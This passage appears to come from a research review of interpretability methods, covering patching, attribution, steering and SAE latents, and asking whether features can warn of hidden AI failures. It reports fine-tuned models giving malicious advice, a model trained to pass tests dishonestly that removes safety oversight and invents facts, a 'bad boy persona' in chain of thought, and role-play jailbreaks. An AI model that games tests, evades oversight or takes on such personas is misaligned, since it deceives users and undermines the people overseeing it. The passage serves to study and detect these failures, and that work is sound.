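The direction of copying matters too. Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not is a test of whether the value is sufficient to produce it. Copying the other way is a test of whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that jointly control an output:

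| How A and B combine | Copy A into the run without the behaviour | Overwrite A in the run with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No change | Behaviour disappears |
| Either is enough | Behaviour appears | No change |

A researcher who tried only one direction could therefore conclude that A was irrelevant. Backups are an example of the second row.

The choice of M can also mislead. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. But if the unpatched model is confidently wrong, any patch that merely damages it will lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. Zhang and Nanda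 (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure or the method of making the second prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

Patching gives stronger evidence if researchers first predict what the patched run should produce. Geiger and colleagues include this step in their theory of causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm the network might be following, match each step to a part of the network, make the same swap in both, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

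In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network is given two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The first input is two triangles, then a triangle and a square, so only the first pair matches. The second input is a square and a triangle, then two triangles, so only the second pair matches. The correct answer to both is "false". The test takes the part of the network thought to hold the result for the first pair and copies its values from the run on the second input into the run on the first. Neither pair should then count as matching, so the answer should become "true". Neither input gives that answer on its own, so a switch to "true" is good evidence that the copied part holds the first comparison. Geiger and colleagues use the term "interchange intervention accuracy" for the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same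 answer.

To study a hidden failure this way, researchers need one prompt that triggers it and a near-identical one that does not. Such a pair is difficult to find if the researchers do not know what triggers the failure.

### Attribution

Steering, ablation and patching all need at least one extra run of the model for each feature. Testing every latent in a dictionary of two million on every prompt would take too much compute. Attribution estimates the effect of every ablation at once from the slope of the model's output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes the calculation.

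Start with a prompt and a completion, the text the model wrote in reply. Let L be the loss on that completion, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A higher loss means a less likely completion. For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the SAE's encoder and measure a feature by the projection of the activations onto its direction. At token t of the prompt this is x_t·dᵢ. Its average is x̄·dᵢ, where x̄ is the mean activation over a large set of prompts. Setting the feature to its average would change the loss by

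ΔL = L(feature at x̄·dᵢ) − L(feature at x_t·dᵢ)

If ΔL is positive, the feature was making the completion more likely.

The approximation treats the loss as a straight line between those two points, so the change is the slope times the distance moved. The gradient g_t contains the slope of the loss with respect to each number in x_t, and the slope along the feature is g_t·dᵢ. The ablation moves the feature from x_t·dᵢ to x̄·dᵢ, a distance of −(x_t − x̄)·dᵢ. Multiplying the two gives

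ΔL ≈ −(g_t·dᵢ) × ((x_t − x̄)·dᵢ)

One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, gives the gradient at every token. The rest of the calculation is only a little arithmetic for each latent.

Suppose the gradient along a feature is −0.2 and the feature is 3 above its average. The predicted change in loss is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6, which would reduce the completion's probability to about 55 per cent of its original value (e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55). A feature with a much steeper gradient of −2 would score zero if it was at its average, because it could have made the completion more likely but did not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend calculating attribution on text that the model itself produced.

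The straight-line assumption fails where the slope changes between the two points. For example, a score might depend on a feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the feature is at 6, the slope is about 0.0025, so attribution predicts that moving the feature to 0 will lower the score by 0.015. The actual drop would be 0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attention produces this kind of error, because a head that already attends almost entirely to one token is on a flat part of its curve. It also found that errors arise when a component pushes the output up directly but down through later layers. If the two effects are 1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the second by a tenth would reduce the estimated total to 0.01. Both errors make important components look unimportant. The researchers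 recommend using attribution as a filter and then patching the top candidates. That removes false positives, but a component the filter ranked too low may never get tested, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the effects they might have missed.

The errors can be large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread in true effects. They trace most of it to how the rest of the network responds to the change. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation:

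ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activations and H is a matrix that describes how the slope changes. The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a warning score for estimates that may be unreliable. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The warning score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

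Neither tool is reliable everywhere. On Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that wrong. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, even a five-step version of the correction reduced the error only from 53 to 49 per cent. Most of these tests were on attention heads and neurons. For SAE latents, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared predictions with real ablations in four models. Gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right far more often than probe-based ones, which supports choosing candidates by attribution instead of correlation.

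### A pipeline for finding the features behind bad answers

Wang and colleagues steered with the latents whose activation changed most after fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed their attribution method because of two weaknesses in this approach. The latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the bad behaviour, and finding them requires a closely related model without the fault, whereas attribution needs only the faulty model.

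They applied it to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and to another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they collected prompts that sometimes led to a good answer and sometimes to a bad one, and sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt. This gave 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

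They then subtracted each latent's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad one, which cancels influences that the two answers share, such as their topic. Suppose the feature above, which has an attribution of 0.6 for the bad answer, has one of −0.3 for the good answer. The difference is 0.9, so setting the feature to its average should multiply the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the differences over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 latents with the highest averages. In the misaligned model, the output words closest to these latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

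As a separate check, the researchers used steering. They suppressed each latent in the faulty model and amplified it in a separate model without the fault, and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. They compared the results with the typical effects of random latents and with the effects of the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. In both cases, whether the researchers suppressed or amplified the latents, more of those chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

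The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it also increased both faults more than any other latent tested did, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative" because GPT-5 described the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Picking the strongest of up to 200 latents tends to exaggerate its effect, but chance is unlikely to explain why the same latent out of two million came first in both cases.

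This is good evidence that the latent can control both behaviours. The evidence that it caused the original bad answers is less direct, because it comes from attribution, which only estimates the effect of ablating the latent. Steering is a different intervention, so it doesn't test that estimate directly. Actually ablating 100 latents would do so and would take little compute.

The study also does not show whether the latent would work as a warning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated attribution on the tokens of the prompt, and each good answer shares its prompt with a bad one, so the latent had the same activation before both and only the gradients differed. Monitoring the latent on the prompt could not have predicted which answer would follow, though it might have identified the riskier prompts. It would probably also raise false alarms, because the ordinary web text that activated the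 latent most strongly was, in GPT-5's description, "long-form political argumentation", much of it emotionally charged.

### Five stages, from hypothesis to monitor

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, argues that researchers have plenty of techniques but seldom combine them in a disciplined way, and proposes a five-stage procedure:

1. Before collecting data, write down what to look for and what would count as success or failure.
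2. Extract candidate features, for example with an SAE.
3. Intervene on the candidates to test whether they affect behaviour.
4. Repeat the tests on reworded and unfamiliar inputs.
5. Measure how the features perform as monitors, including the cost of their mistakes.

Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had already worked out which attention heads produce this answer, so Munigety could check the results against theirs. Munigety first used patching to find where to look. A single head in layer 9 had a recovery score of 1.02, slightly more than the whole gap, which is possible because other heads have the opposite effect. The heads that mattered most matched the earlier findings.

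Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on layer 9 at the last token of the prompt. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer (an average of 30 to 52) and weakly active when it was the repeated name (0 to 7). Based on correlation alone, these features would appear to decide the answer.

Ablation had a smaller effect. Removing a name's feature lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. From the model's usual difference of 3.73, that would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1. With fifteen such features removed together, the model still answered correctly on 98 per cent of prompts. The features contributed to the answer but were not necessary for it. The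 fifteen features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the model may have had other routes to the same answer.

The features that distinguished the two roles most sharply did not have the largest effects when ablated. Across the top ten features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. Munigety sensibly warns against ranking features by selectivity, but ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and the least selective of the ten features had one of the smaller effects, contrary to the trend.

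Rewording the prompts showed more clearly that a feature can predict a behaviour while contributing little to it. Munigety changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features remained almost as active as before, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and for one name, Sid, from 0.85 to 0.08. The layer 9 head still had a recovery score of 0.96, so the model was using the same head to solve the task but depended less on these features. On names absent from the SAE's training data, other features became the most active, so a list of features drawn up on familiar inputs would have missed them.

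As monitors, the features had an AUC of 1.00 on both the original and the reworded prompts, even though their causal effect had halved. However, the negative prompts did not contain the name, so a simple text search would have scored just as well. At a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate rose from about 1 to 4 per cent after the rewording.

For the last stage, Munigety imagined a customer service system that sometimes addresses a reply to the wrong person. Munigety assumed that 2 per cent of queries contain such an error, and that each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm $0.42. At the best threshold, the monitor reduced the expected cost from $1,000 to $8.96 per thousand queries. But the features detect which name is the answer, not whether the model has got it wrong. GPT-2 small chose the right name on every prompt in the original test batch, so that batch could not be used to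 measure how many errors the monitor would catch.

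## Does a feature that steers a model show how the model works?

Steering shows that a feature can change a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that feature to produce it. A car will roll if enough people push it, whether or not its engine works. To find out whether a model normally uses a feature, researchers have to look at the values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. Che and Li turned this idea into a set of tests and applied them mainly to features that other researchers had published. One feature that steered its model strongly had almost no effect at the values it took on ordinary inputs.

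### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li separate four claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between inputs that show the behaviour and inputs that do not | The difference holds on new inputs |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with the value it reaches compared with the natural range |
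| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

Installation and removal are the two directions of patching. Both need a target input c₁, which tends to produce the behaviour, and a matched comparison input c₀, which tends not to. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on these inputs, and let Y(c, z) be how much of the behaviour appears when the model processes input c with the feature set to z. The natural contrast, averaged over many pairs, is

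Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target. The scores are the shares of the natural contrast that each one accounts for:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's natural value reproduces the whole difference. A removal score of 1 means that removing that value eliminates the difference.

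Downstream rescue starts with the target input and an edit early in the network that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researchers leave that edit in place, restore the feature to its natural value at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour comes back:

rescue = (Y_restored − Y_edited) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_edited)

Che and Li asked Llama 3.1 8B 400 questions about things it knew and 400 matched questions about things it did not. They counted an answer as an abstention if the model expressed uncertainty, declined, or said that the thing did not exist instead of giving a substantive reply. Llama abstained on 120 of the first set and 299 of the second, so the natural contrast was 179. They then tested the direction in the activations given by the difference between the averages for known and unknown things. Installing its "unknown" value in the questions about known things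 raised abstentions from 120 to 280, a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it from the questions about unknown things lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, a score of 12/179, or 0.07. For the rescue test, an earlier edit lowered abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised them to 262, a score of 13/50, or 0.26.

Che and Li measure sufficiency with the installation score, and how much the model uses a feature with the larger of the removal and rescue scores. They use the larger score because either test can miss a feature that the model uses, depending on whether other components duplicate the feature's signal or have to act alongside it. By these measures, the Llama direction is nearly sufficient for abstention (0.89), but the model depends on it only weakly (0.26).

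### The "unknown entity" feature

The main audit concerned two SAE latents that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. They asked Google's Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the SAE's latents and found one that was active mostly on unknown entities and another mostly on known ones. Steering with the first made the chat version of the model decline to answer nearly every question about an unknown entity. This result could suggest that the model uses the latent to recognise the limits of its knowledge. If so, the latent could help to warn of fabricated answers.

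Che and Li confirmed both the association and the control. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent with an AUC of 0.745. Steering at the published strength raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33 to 79 per cent, with similar increases for all four types of entity. (The original method of scoring, which searched for set phrases, would have put the second figure at 92 per cent.)

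That steering was very strong. It added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, which pushed the latent to about 118. Without steering, the latent's median value on a new set of 400 questions was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. Che and Li therefore ran those questions with the latent left alone, with it set to 15.5 (near the top of its natural range), and with it set to 118.

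| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (about the 95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
| 118 (the value published steering reaches) | 49.0% |

The increase of 1.5 percentage points at the natural value could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2. The 12-point increase at the extreme value is much clearer. It is far smaller than the 46-point increase from published steering, probably because the published method edits every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, while this experiment edited only one token. The 1.5-point increase is better compared with the 12-point increase, because those two edits differ only in strength.

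Installation gave a similar result. In 148 matched pairs of questions, Gemma abstained 45 times when the entity was known and 86 times when it was unknown. Setting the unknown-entity latent to its "unknown" value in the questions about known entities added a net five abstentions out of a possible 41, or 0.12 of the natural contrast. Removal scored 0.07. For the known-entity latent, installation scored 0.05 and removal 0.20. None of these four scores can be distinguished from zero, but the 0.12 has an upper limit of 0.34, so the unknown-entity latent's natural value is unlikely to account for much more than a third of the difference in abstentions. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either latent, so the model may use them more than the removal scores suggest.

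Another experiment makes the choice of token a less likely explanation. The same question can call a video game "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs Gemma was right 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. The common name also raised the known-entity latent. Copying the full residual stream at the chosen token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered almost all of the gain (10.6 points). Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The activations at that token therefore contained the information that improved accuracy, but the latent did not carry it.

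### Features that pass the tests

These weak results would mean little if natural values never had much effect, so Che and Li tested a refusal direction. They fitted it using prompts that differed only in whether they told Gemma to answer or refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on the refusal prompts, at only one token and one layer, raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts.

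Che and Li got their strongest results on a grammar task. Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, has to choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Marks and colleagues (2025) had identified SAE features involved in this choice, and Che and Li tested 147 of them, across six layers, on nouns the earlier work had not used. The table compares these 147 features with the other features.

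| What they tested | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The 147 agreement features together almost fully account for the choice of verb. Random sets of the same size, matched for how often they fire, changed the difference between the two verbs' logits by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. This shows that a set of SAE features can pass the tests on a simple grammatical task in a tiny model. It doesn't show whether a single latent for something like deception could pass them in a large model.

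The two known–unknown directions have the same label, and the researchers found both by the same method, but their scores are almost opposite. The Llama direction can produce abstention on its own, but the model abstains nearly as often without it, which would be consistent with other components carrying the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates 61 per cent of the contrast, while installing it reproduces only 27 per cent, which would fit a signal that works only in combination with others. Running one test in one model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other model.

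Gemma's direction also helps to explain the weak result for the SAE latents. Removing the direction had a clear effect, while removing the unknown-entity latent at the same token did not, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two effects do not overlap. The model seems to depend on a representation of whether it knows the entity, but this one latent captures little of that representation.

The scores also depend on how researchers write a value into the model. For the results in the table, Che and Li added the required changes along the agreement features' own directions. They also tried searching for a change to the activations that would make the SAE's encoder output exactly the requested values. The second method matched those values far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take their input from the residual stream, not from the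 encoder's output, so an edit that produces the requested feature values can still have the wrong effect on the model.

### Why steering can work for the wrong reasons

Setting a feature to four times its natural maximum can set off computations in later layers that ordinary text never triggers. Che and Li think this is why published steering had so much more effect than natural values did. Even without a large value, an edit can create an artificial effect by opening a route through the network that is normally closed.

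*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes only from the third unit. The first unit also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

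Suppose researchers run the network on 3 and patch in a value from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. Neither of the two units in the patched direction plays any part in the normal computation, even though the result makes the direction seem to hold the input. The first unit's value differed between the runs, and the patch used that difference to activate the second unit, which changed the output.

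Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. They copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the right name. Copying all the neurons in layer 8 slightly increased the preference, by 8 per cent. But copying only a single direction among those neurons, which they had trained to have an effect, reduced it by 46.7 per cent. The layer compresses 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers before passing them on, so at least three quarters of the dimensions cannot influence anything later in the model. When the researchers removed those dimensions from the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, which shows that most of the original effect depended on the disconnected part.

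*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that the pathway was dormant. Makelov and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out and the patch disturbs the balance. They think this is unlikely because, by their reasoning, almost every such layer between two communicating parts of a model would need a cancelling pair. They also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and a direction they found there kept most of its effect in the same check. The entity latents are in the residual stream, so this particular construction does not directly explain why they steer so well.

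Training a direction to have a large effect can exaggerate its importance in the residual stream too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained directions to change a model's answer and compared the effect of patching each direction with that of copying the entire residual-stream state at the same place. In six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, even though the whole state includes everything the direction could carry. This can happen only if the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way, or if patching the direction alone changes how later layers respond.

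In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge whether a film review was positive. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9 per cent of the full difference between a positive and a negative review, while the trained direction moved it by 86 per cent. The direction made later layers attend more to the verb, and when Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed, nearly all of its extra effect over the whole state disappeared. When they trained directions to match the whole state's effect, the results stayed close to it, so most of the extra effect came from rewarding a large effect in training. SAE latents aren't trained to have a large steering effect, but picking the strongest steerer out of hundreds may favour exaggerated effects in a similar way. Copying the whole state at the same place would be an easy check.

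Steering also affects more than its target. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured two side effects. The first was instability, meaning how much the direction of the change in the output logits varied between texts. The second was how many features in a later layer changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output. For features selected in the two larger models, the average cosine between the effect on one text and the average effect was only about 0.2, so the same feature could have quite different effects in different contexts. If steering a "deception" feature makes a model lie more, the lies might therefore come from other features that changed with it.

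Duan also tried to predict side effects without steering, using statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. Predictions of how many later features would be disturbed had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the measured numbers. Using the predictions to choose features worked less consistently. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were both more stable and less disruptive than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia they were only more stable, in Llama they were only less disruptive, and in Gemma the one improvement was very small. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. These experiments used a steering strength of 1, compared with 400 for the entity latent, so they may be weak evidence about side effects at the strengths people often use.

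### Why a null result can mislead too

A feature may matter even if removing it changes nothing in a given test. Setting the refusal direction to its average for answered prompts, at one token and one layer, lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while ablating it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. A single-token test would have missed most of the direction's role. The 0.07 removal score for the Llama direction also comes from a single-token test, so it could understate that direction's role.

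A score may also be low because other components take over from the ablated one. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found refusal features in Gemma and Llama that stay inactive until others are suppressed, then compensate for them. A monitor that tracked only the features active in normal use would miss these backups, and ablating the active features one at a time could make each look dispensable.

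The choice of SAE also matters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied perhaps the simplest kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. They removed such features layer by layer in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and at one layer of GPT-2 small. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing comparable features did. This is good evidence that these features usually contribute something, but the contribution was often small. For ordinary nouns, the largest category, the average drop was 0.063 logits, which cuts the word's odds by about 6 per cent.

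Cho and colleagues then checked whether the word kept roughly its old place in the ranking of possible next tokens, as read out at the same layer. With SAEs from one collection, LlamaScope, the word did so for 96 to 98 per cent of features. With other SAEs, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent in four of the five tests that covered a whole model. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to how the SAEs were trained, but they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the others only on Gemma models, so the models may be part of the reason. Results also differed between SAE collections on the same model, Gemma-3-1B. Removing features had a significant effect at 9 of 26 layers with one collection and at 18 of 25 with another. A null result may therefore depend on the SAEs as well as on the model.

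### Features that steer but never fire

A latent can match a concept's direction almost exactly and still be useless as a monitor. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows how this happens in a toy model whose true directions are known by design. The model compresses 32 concepts into eight numbers, and in practice represents only 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on those eight numbers, matched each concept to the latent with the closest direction, and checked whether that latent became active when the concept was present.

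In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a closely matching latent, but two concepts never made their matching latent fire. The cause was superposition, in which the model had stored some concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. An SAE latent cannot take negative values, so it fired for one concept in the pair and stayed at zero for the other. The latent's cosine with the concept it missed was still above 0.999 when the sign was ignored.

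Those latents could still steer the model. When Bal pushed one of them in the negative direction, the neglected concept rose about 310 times as much as the other concepts moved on average. Ablating the same latent had no effect, because it was already at zero. A steering test would therefore have shown excellent control over the concept, even though a monitor that checked whether the latent was active would never have detected the concept.

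It is hard to say how common such latents are. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it reports that up to 77 per cent of apparently recovered features had no causal effect. That figure is 17 out of 22 matches in an SAE that Bal deliberately set up to perform badly, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as close enough to meet the paper's standard for recovery. In a rerun limited to matches that met the standard, 3 of 18 never fired in the bad SAE and 2 of 22 never fired in the good one. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a match that met a looser standard, and one of those matches never fired. These numbers are too small to give a rate for large models, but they show that the problem can occur even in a good SAE. Researchers can easily check for it by running examples of the concept through the SAE and seeing whether the latent ever fires.

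### What this means for a warning feature

Suppose researchers suspect that a latent warns of sabotage, and their only causal evidence is that amplifying it makes the model sabotage its work. This shows that they can use the latent to control the model, but they do not yet know whether it rises before sabotage that nobody induced, as a warning must. They also do not know whether the model itself uses the latent when it sabotages its work. If it does, they have a reason to expect the warning to work in untested situations.

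The researchers can fill some of the gaps without examples of real sabotage. They can record the latent's values on a large body of ordinary text and steer again within that range. If the effect vanishes, as it nearly did for the unknown-entity latent, the original result is weak evidence about how the model normally works. But the recorded range may be incomplete, because a latent for a rare failure might reach its highest values only when that failure occurs.

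The tests for sufficiency and use are harder to apply because they need matched inputs with and without the failure. Model organisms can supply these inputs, but only for a planted fault. Che and Li tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is also uncertain how their results carry over to the models whose hidden failures matter most.

A latent that does badly on these tests may still be worth monitoring. The unknown-entity latent separates known from unknown entities moderately well, even though its natural value has little effect on abstention. But using such a latent as a warning requires evidence that it predicts failures, and a strong steering result does not provide that evidence. This matters most when the latent is inactive, because a developer who has only steered with it has no grounds for treating inactivity as a sign that the model is safe.

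## Did features give early warning in models fine-tuned on bad data?

The best-known evidence that a feature can warn of a hidden failure comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5 per cent of the data was bad, a feature they call the "toxic persona" became more active, but the copies still scored zero on a test for misalignment. The feature was therefore more sensitive to bad data than the test. It is less certain that the feature warned of a failure, because the study does not show that anything was wrong with those copies.

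### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model's behaviour therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

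Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

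In the reinforcement learning experiments on OpenAI's o3-mini mentioned earlier, some misaligned models wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer.

Their main test consists of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o grades the answers, and the misalignment score is the percentage that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The researchers replace incoherent answers with new samples. Scores on such tests depend heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a set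 of 48.

### How the researchers found the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which means comparing a model's features before and after further training. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They trained their SAE of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data and allowing 64 latents to be active at each token.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test questions and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
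3. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
5. For each of the 40, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment under this limit.

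Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the buildings they had attacked. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

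Steering the original GPT-4o by amplifying latent #10 made it misaligned, and suppressing the latent made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that suppression almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Answers steered strongly enough to be misaligned were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

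This is good evidence that the latent can control misalignment. But the experiments do not show that its natural value is enough to cause misalignment, because Wang and colleagues set steering strengths relative to the overall size of the activations, not to the latent's natural range. Another result suggests why fine-tuning raises the latent. When they amplified it in the original model, the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset became more likely, while almost all the sets of correct answers became less likely. Activating the toxic persona is therefore an easy way for the model to fit the bad examples. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens the persona for this reason, and that its other behaviors come with it.

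Among the fine-tuned models compared, the rise in latent #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. For some latents, the average activation on a single question was enough to separate the two groups. But the comparison included the nine models used to rank the latents, and the test had already identified which models were misaligned. Showing that the latent could warn of something the test missed would require models that had passed the test.

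### Two warnings behind a score of zero

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. With insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, latent #10 rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment had appeared by 25 per cent for health advice and by 75 per cent for code.

The other warning came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that passed tests dishonestly, for example by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected results. This model also scored zero for misalignment, but latent #10 was more active in it than in a matched model trained on honest answers, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

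In additional tests, the cheating model was more likely than the honest one to give confident answers that required tools it did not have, to remove safety oversight when oversight conflicted with its task, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. Latent #10 may have contributed to these failures, because amplifying it in the original GPT-4o increased both sabotage of oversight and invented facts. Amplifying it did not increase false answers about tools, but amplifying a separate latent for deception did.

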